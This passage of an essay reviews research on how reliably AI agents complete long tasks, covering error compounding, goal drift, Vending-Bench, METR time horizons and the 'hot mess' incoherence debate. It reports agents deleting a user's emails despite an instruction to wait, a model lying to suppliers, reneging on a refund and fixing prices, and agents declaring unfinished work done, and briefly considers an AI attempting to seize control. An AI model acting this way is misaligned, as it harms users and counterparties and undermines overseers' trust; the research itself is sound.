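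Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.693/e

With a fatal error rate of 1% per step, this half-success length is about 69 steps. At 0.1% it is about 693. On a task of 1,000 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, and one with 99.9% accuracy would succeed more than a third of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

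Many toy models leave this problem out. The corridor agent whose moves failed one time in ten still reached G, because each failed move only delayed it by one step. An agent working in a firm can make more harmful mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a customer the wrong contract.

### What repair does

Few errors are immediately fatal to a task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. Only 0.1% of steps then contain a fatal error, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. If it corrected 99% of its mistakes, that length would rise to about 6,930 steps. Reducing the share of mistakes that go uncorrected by a factor of ten therefore helps as much as reducing the error rate by the same factor.

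An agent can also check its work at intervals. Suppose a task has ten stages of 69 steps each, and the agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each step. Its chance of completing all 690 steps without an error is about one in a thousand. But if it can reliably test for errors at the end of each stage and redo any stage that fails, each stage will take two attempts on average, and the agent will almost always finish the task, after about 1,380 steps.

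How much an agent gains from redoing bad work depends heavily on how well its test detects faults. If the test misses one faulty stage in ten, the finished work is free of faults only 39% of the time. If it misses half of them, that falls to below 2%.

In talks in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the formula to argue that language models of the usual kind are doomed. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun assumed that every token has some probability e of making the answer wrong, and that later tokens can't correct it. If so, the chance that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length.

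The algebra is right, but the assumptions no longer look plausible. If e is 0.1% per token, the formula implies that a model would stay correct for 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Current models often write more than that when reasoning about a hard problem, and they reach correct answers after abandoning one approach and trying another. The choice of many tokens also matters little, because several words would do equally well. LeCun's formula does show that long generation requires either a tiny error rate per token or a lot of error correction, but it gives no reason to think that language models can't meet that requirement.

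### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple model overestimates the chance of failure because it leaves out error correction. It can also underestimate that chance because it treats errors as independent, when one mistake often makes the next more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a system learns by copying an expert, its total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a system that copies a human driver might err on one step in a thousand while it stays where the driver would be. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a situation the driver never demonstrated, and it may err on every step from then on. Over 100 steps, such a system would average about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if its errors were independent. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner partly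 in situations that its own actions had produced, and they tested this on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

Language models also begin by imitating, since they first learn to predict text that people wrote. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, and it had to keep a running total as new words arrived. Accuracy per step fell as the runs got longer. The researchers then varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and models made more mistakes on the next step when the record contained more of them. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The error rate e can therefore change during a task, and how much it rises after mistakes depends on how the model works.

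Clustering can also raise the success rate on long tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk of a fatal error and the other half carry a 2% risk per step. The average rate is still 1%, but the agent completes half of all 693-step tasks, whereas the independent model predicts 0.1%. So if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the agent may be good at repairing mistakes, or some of the long tasks may be easy for it.

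An agent can also choose badly because it fails to anticipate its own later actions. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study policies derived from a predictive model. At each step, the policy takes the actions the model predicts on the assumption that the goal will be achieved. Their example is a mountain race in which the runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest. On the ridge, one of two later turns leads to the finish and the other into a chasm. Both turns in the forest lead to the finish, but that route is slower and earns the reward only three times in four.

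The model treats the runner's later turn as random, so it gives the ridge a success rate of one half. The resulting policy chooses the forest 60% of the time. But at the junction on the ridge, the same policy would always turn towards the finish, because nobody who falls into the chasm wins. The ridge would therefore succeed every time. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence, a narrower use of the word than consistency among preferences. A more accurate predictive model would not remove it, because the model's predictions are already correct for runners who turn at random.

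Training the policy on its own actions reduces the mismatch, and Karwowski and Douglas prove that it also raises the average return. In the race, if each round of training imitates only the policy's own successful runs, the odds of choosing the ridge over the forest go from 2:3 to 8:9 and then to 32:27. After two rounds, the policy is therefore more likely to choose the ridge. Developers do something similar when they train language models on the models' own attempts at tasks, although Karwowski and Douglas regard the exact connection as an open problem.

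They also use 140 small MDPs to link incoherence to effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead an agent must search before it can safely treat all later actions as random. In the mountain race, a one-step search is too short, but a two-step search finds the safe turn and therefore the better route. This suggests that such incoherence depends partly on the environment. However, these environments are small enough to solve exactly, so they don't show how much the mechanism affects a language model at work in a company.

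### Losing the goal on the way

The errors described so far do not change the agent's goal. In goal drift, the agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, though it may continue to work competently. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. As the record of the run got longer, the agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained, and this tendency correlated with drift. This resembles the running-total experiment, except that the agent repeats a course of action instead of an arithmetic error.

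*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists drift, losing track of an earlier decision, and declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures of language-model agents. The survey also separates three things that researchers often confuse: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once (its context), and whether information survives from one step or session to another. The software around a model, called a harness, can keep a long task going with a short context by repeatedly summarising the earlier work, but each summary may leave out something the agent will need.

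An instruction about what not to do is easy to lose in this way because it may not be relevant to the work for hours. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving such an instruction, the instruction has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty summaries. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had begun deleting emails from Yue's inbox despite an instruction to wait for approval. The agent kept its goal of clearing the inbox but lost the instruction to wait, which Yue attributed to the harness compressing the conversation because the inbox was so large.

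A designer can reduce this risk by storing permanent instructions outside the summarised text and showing them to the model at every step. More generally, Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Anyone who cites drift as evidence that language models can't hold a goal therefore has to show that the model causes the drift, not the harness.

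### Running a vending machine

Running a business is a good test of these problems because many of the daily decisions are easy but must fit together for months. Backlund and Petersson (2025), at Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* on this idea. An agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, restocks the machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee of 2 dollars. A full run can use more than 20 million tokens. A model that could not repair its errors would complete a run of that length half the time only if it averaged no more than one fatal error per 29 million tokens or so.

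In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about 2,200 dollars, compared with 844 dollars for the one human who tried it, but it lost money in its worst run. Models assumed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, forgot orders, or fell into long digressions from which they seldom recovered. In one run, a model that believed it had closed the business tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns were not clearly related to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory does not seem to have been the main cause.

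Later models have been much steadier. Andon Labs replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, and in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led it with about 5,500 dollars. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 8,000 dollars. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about 63,000 dollars in the year, so these models can keep a business going but still don't run it well.

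Opus 4.6 earned more but also behaved worse in some ways. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay, and arranged to fix prices in a version of the test with competing machines. In this test, at least, greater consistency made misconduct more purposeful, since these actions all served the assigned goal, unlike the call to the FBI, which was a breakdown that helped no goal.

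### How METR measures the length of tasks

The most widely cited evidence about long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) covers the abilities of public models that bear on AI research. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models appear weaker at work that calls for judgement and gives no clear, fast feedback.

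The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes half the time. To measure it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the probability of success p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

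The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. If t is in minutes, α is 7 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. This agent would succeed on about 73% of tasks half that long and about 27% of tasks twice that long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to do it, and not, as people often assume, how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than humans. The human time is closer to what a new hire would need than what someone who already knows the project would need. A task also has to be a single unit of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only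 to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Success on such a task is therefore some evidence of coherence over many steps.

The estimates for long tasks are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which preceded the November update, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a human eight hours or more. METR had human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update adds much longer tasks.

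The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate, but a bias that grew with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test for such a bias, which could arise if, for example, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

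Horizons can also understate what agents do on some projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, discusses 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. A compiler is unusually easy to check because a developer can run test programs through it after every change, so it is close to the ideal case of a long task made of stages with a good test for each.

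### Is there a constant half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher, compared METR's data with the simple error model. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task takes. Success then follows the same law as radioactive decay:

success = 2^(−t/h)

where h, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord found that this fitted the data reasonably well. If it holds, high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth. An agent that completes forty-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

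A good fit to average success rates doesn't prove that agents fail in this way. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential decay and METR's curve to results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. They differ most on tasks far beyond the horizon. If both curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons, then on a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon, exponential decay predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, while METR's curve predicts about 6%. This difference matters a great deal to someone who can make many attempts at a task.

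METR's results for GPT-5 are evidence against the half-life model, in which failures occur at random at a constant rate. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt carried the risk that the half-life model assigns, six attempts at the same task would all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time. So GPT-5's failures depended much more on the task than on bad luck during the attempt. Some tasks probably contained an obstacle it could not get past, and spreading the difficulty of that obstacle over the length of the task would give a poor estimate of the risk at each step.

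*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) finds another departure in a statistical reanalysis of results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount every time the time a task takes humans doubles. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relation from the data instead, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

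Under a constant half-life, an agent that completes 90% of 3-minute tasks should complete only 35% of 30-minute tasks. Because of the flat stretch, the real drop is much smaller. Nguyen and Fithian's result suggests that the time a human needs for a task is a poor substitute for the number of steps in the error formula, at least on short tasks. Their method doesn't use release dates, so they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

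Ord noticed that human success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant half-life would predict, and suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. If so, agents could be doing worse than humans partly because they are worse at correcting their mistakes. An agent would then gain most on tasks where feedback reveals where it went wrong.

### Work without a quick check

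Software provides many signals that something has gone wrong, because programs crash and tests fail. METR's older tasks also have clear specifications and criteria that a computer can score. A model that completes a week-long task of this kind has kept many dependent decisions in line with a given goal. This is strong evidence against the claim that errors must ruin any long task. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, where the agent also has to decide what to aim for and notice by itself when it is failing.

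In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI similarly found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

METR's November update tried to measure this directly. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. None of the evaluations was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier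 were clearly below it. Judgement is therefore improving too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on work that its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

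Two of these weaknesses matter for the error model. An agent that relies on its first attempt doesn't repair its errors, and one that prefers its own work to better work will pass faulty stages when it tests them. In the earlier example of ten stages, a test that missed half the faults left the agent with less than a 2% chance of sound work, however often it tried again. Such an agent could do very well when a computer scores each stage and badly when it has to score itself.

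OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite, the company reported, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap at 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one from Google's. Those ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

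The larger figure is Naam's reconstruction, and METR did not measure it. Naam discusses the objection that some real requests may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming a constant half-life, this would shorten the measured horizon by a factor of about 3.7, which explains only a small part of the gap. The share of impossible requests would have to be very close to 20% to explain all of it. A difference in context could explain more, because employees' requests often depend on unwritten knowledge.

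Poor results on open-ended work don't establish that a model is incoherent. A researcher who picks a dull question and works on it steadily for a month is coherent but has poor judgement. An evaluator also can't tell from a low grade whether the errors behind it were consistent or random. To find incoherence, the evaluator would have to check whether the model's choices worked against one another during the run, as when agents on the first Vending-Bench forgot their own orders.

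An attempt to take control from humans would be more like open-ended work than like METR's software tasks. Nobody would give the agent a specification or a scoring program, and people who discovered a failed attempt might prevent another. But some parts, such as breaking into a computer, would give the agent feedback as quick and clear as it would get in any programming task.

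## Measuring how coherent language models are

A model can score low on a long task because it lacks the required ability, has the ability but fails to use it, or performs inconsistently across attempts. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure these causes separately.

### Using abilities for a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is narrower than the usual sense of the word, because it covers only the goal in the model's instructions. Their formula compares three average scores on a task:

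goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (attainable score − random score)

The random score is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random. The attainable score is what the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A result of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random towers average 15 cm, and a model that measured the blocks as well as it can would average 18 cm. If its towers average 17.4 cm, it has gained 2.4 cm over random out of a possible 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2.4/3 = 0.8. A less able model might be able to average only 16.5 cm. If it does, it scores 1, even though its towers are lower.

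The attainable score is the hard part to estimate. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that split into subtasks and tested each model on the subtasks separately. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it had in the separate tests.

All the tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Measuring a block gave its height with a random error of about 10%, so a model could get a better estimate by measuring several times. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the model knew the heights and had to work out how to split the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which tested how many arrangements it considered. A harder version also required it to build the towers, while the simulator replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes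 inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined this harder version with the noisy measurements.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. The clearest failing was that every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build.

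Conversation length did not explain the drop in measurement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the attainable level. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The measure therefore seems to capture a property of the model that is fairly stable across tasks.

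Models used the same ability less when it was part of a larger task, which looks like a small-scale version of what critics of the catastrophe argument describe. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their building plans about as well inside the larger task as outside it. A coherent model could also score low because it was pursuing another goal. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, for example, which could lead it to stop measuring early.

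*GDM paper*, an online commentary on the work, objects that the test was mostly saturated when it appeared. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. Everitt and colleagues could not say with certainty that the two best models fell short of full goal-directedness. With scores this high, the test can't show whether later models have improved. The commentary adds that the method works only when performance on the parts of a task mathematically predicts performance on the whole task. This excludes much of the work in a firm, where deciding what the parts are is a large share of the job.

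### A language model in a gridworld

Everitt's measure also does not account for what a model believes about its surroundings. An agent with a wrong map may walk away from its goal while trying to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They gave the model a complete text map of a square board, and it moved one square at a time towards a goal. The boards had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to full mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated ten boards and ran the model ten times on each. They checked whether each move lay on a shortest path.

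Even here, the model did worse as complexity increased. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on boards of side 7 to 79% on boards of side 15. Walls had a larger effect, reducing the share from 100% on open floors to two thirds in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a board, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

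The corridor method would solve any of these boards exactly, because the largest has only 225 squares. GPT-OSS-20B could see the whole board too, but it did worse as the boards grew. The researchers chose fully visible boards partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when they could see only part of a board, often revisiting the same areas. But GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, so its rate of decline is weak evidence of how the best systems would do.

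The researchers then examined the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read specific information from a model's internal activity. Their better probes correctly identified what occupied a square about 70% of the time. The rough map they recovered placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often left out the walls.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on this recovered map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real board were right on the map. In these cases the model may have been heading sensibly for the goal on a board it had misread. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on open ground. The probes also show only a correlation. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they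 altered every layer of the network at once.

A different probe predicted the model's next ten moves before the model made them. It got the first move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the board, compared with 42% before. Longer plans were much harder to predict. The best probe got the first five moves right in only 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The map also became harder to decode after the model had reasoned, which suggests that reasoning had narrowed the model's focus to the next step. A short plan can be enough for an agent that reasons again before every move, as long as it can still see the board.

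### What behaviour leaves open

On some boards, GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to get through a locked door before it could reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who saw only the boards with locked doors would naturally conclude that the model was pursuing the goal and using the key as a means to reach it.

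Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The boards with doors could not have revealed this attraction to keys, because fetching the key was the right thing to do there. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position during training hid the agent's preference in the same way.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalise this difficulty in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on what its past behaviour alone can reveal, even in principle, about its actions in a new environment. Prediction is difficult partly because, as Arghal and colleagues put it, the agent's world model may differ from the real environment in ways the observer does not know about.

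Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They consider a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this piece, any cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Testing it in a new maze could distinguish some of these goals, but one can always add another condition to create a new candidate goal. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting some, so aimless wandering counts as optimal. If a second mouse is present, walking away from the cheese could be a bluff.

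Examining a model's internals may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can encode the same goal in too many different ways. This is weak evidence against the gridworld probes, which read the activity of a single model while it worked on a known problem. It is a better reason to doubt that a probe for goals would transfer between models.

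Their objection also matters less for some purposes than for others. Someone guarding the last piece of cheese doesn't need to know which of these goals the mouse has, because all of them lead it to the cheese. But a developer who wants to predict how a model will act in a situation unlike any of its tests does need to know its goal, and the model's observed behaviour is least informative about such situations.

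### The hot mess hypothesis

None of these measures directly tests whether more capable systems are more coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed in 2023 that the more intelligent an entity is, the less its behaviour fits the pursuit of a single goal. On this "hot mess" view, a very intelligent machine would behave incoherently, as people often do.

Sohl-Dickstein supported the hypothesis with a small survey. Four people compiled a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

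The survey recorded the opinions of eleven raters, who agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. They may also have found a sea anemone's aims easier to identify than a crow's, and so mistaken complicated aims for confused ones. The survey question combined how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour with how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that a thermostat beats Google on the first criterion because it has only one simple aim. A company with hundreds of products has many aims, but they need not conflict.

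### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to replace opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave the same model the same task many times and examined whether its failures resembled one another, using a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its separate answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

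error-incoherence = variance / error

with both quantities summed over all the tasks.

The simplest example is a software test, where a model's code scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes in 27 of 30 attempts, the average score is 0.9 and the error is 0.1. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the remaining 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. If the code passes in only 3 of 30, the error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is again 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1.

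For a single test like this, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. For many tests, it is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed on a test the model has just failed, so a low value means that the model keeps failing the same tests. METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, and those failures would count as bias.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.15 is squared bias (consistent error) and 0.05 is variance (random error). Its error-incoherence is 0.25. Another has an error of 0.02, of which 0.002 is squared bias and 0.018 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second model has less of both kinds of error, but it counts as more incoherent because its squared bias is smaller by a larger factor than its variance.

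Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. Safety questions without fixed options had no right answer from which to measure bias, so for those they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

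### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most consistent result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found this across the models and tasks when they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions that coding agents took. On one question about disconnection, chosen as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

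One commentator on the study called this result trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are random. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean more variance. A coding agent that fails a hard test on all 30 attempts has no variance on that test, so a model that could not do the harder tasks would have looked more consistent on them.

Difficulty could still explain the pattern, because models reason for longer about harder questions. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though their accuracy was about the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the model. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. It accepts that length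 and error-incoherence are correlated but denies that the experiment shows why.

Extra reasoning alone probably doesn't make a model's answers less consistent. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may run unusually long because the model is already having trouble with the task.

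*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests how to distinguish three causes of a model's errors. The model may have read the crucial information and lost track of it, never looked for it, or understood everything and weighed it badly. Repeating the information just before the decision should correct the errors of a model that lost track. Giving the model an easy way to ask for more information should help if it never looked. Errors that remained after both changes would suggest a problem with the model's values. The post predicts that losing track accounts for most of the scatter, which would fit what Arike and colleagues found about goal drift, but it reports no experiment.

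The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models answered more questions correctly at every level of difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions for Gemma3, Google's family of open models, but not for Meta's Llama3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

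Hägele and colleagues also built a toy model to test whether a network learns its objective sooner than it learns to pursue it steadily. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step of a simple program that moves down a bowl-shaped mathematical function towards its lowest point. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks generally ended nearer the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep to it over a long sequence of steps.

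This is a neat experiment, but its results are hard to extend to advanced AI. The networks learned only by copying correct steps, and Ross and Bagnell found that errors build up quickly under that condition, whereas developers also train language models on the models' own attempts. The networks also always gave the same output for the same input, so the variance was between starting points, not between repeated attempts. A small network that always stops short of the bottom has a large bias because it can't follow the path, not because it has adopted a different goal.

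Averaging several answers reduces variance, as statistical theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the second model in the earlier example averaged nine attempts, its variance would fall from 0.018 to 0.002, its total error would fall to 0.004, and its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

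An agent often can't repeat an action and average the results, for example when it deletes a file. Hägele and colleagues note this limit, but expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance too. An agent can also draft several plans and compare them before acting. Where this is possible, random errors are among the easier ones to remove, so high error-incoherence in a model on its own may not carry over to a system built around it.

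### The dispute over what the results mean

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* appeared in February 2026, soon after the paper it criticises. It accepts that the researchers could honestly have reported a link between error-incoherence and task length. On model size, it argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, but that the paper's summary emphasises the exceptions. With Gemma3, for example, error-incoherence fell as the models grew on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

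One of the researchers replied that two of the three kinds of evidence about intelligence showed a clear link with incoherence, but those two were the survey of opinions and the toy optimiser. The evidence from language models was mixed. Anthropic's revised blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which seems accurate.

The critique's other main objection is to the word "incoherence", because an agent whose errors differ between attempts isn't necessarily working against itself. A model with very little bias and slightly more variance would be highly incoherent by this measure, but could still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

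The two meanings can differ widely, as in rock-paper-scissors. A skilled player chooses at random because any pattern would help an opponent. If a researcher treated one move as the right answer, the player would have high variance despite playing perfectly. A reader of the critique raised this problem for games in general. It doesn't affect Hägele and colleagues' tasks, which had fixed right answers, but it limits the measure's usefulness in settings that reward unpredictability.

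The paper also gives a general reason to expect incoherence. It treats a language model as a dynamical system, whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Systems that optimise a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all such systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. The critique replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training reliably produces. One of the researchers agreed that nearly every interesting property is this rare, and said the point was that developers have to work for all of them. On that reading the argument is sound but shows very little, because developers do work hard to make models complete long tasks, and the rarity of optimisers doesn't indicate how much of that work remains.

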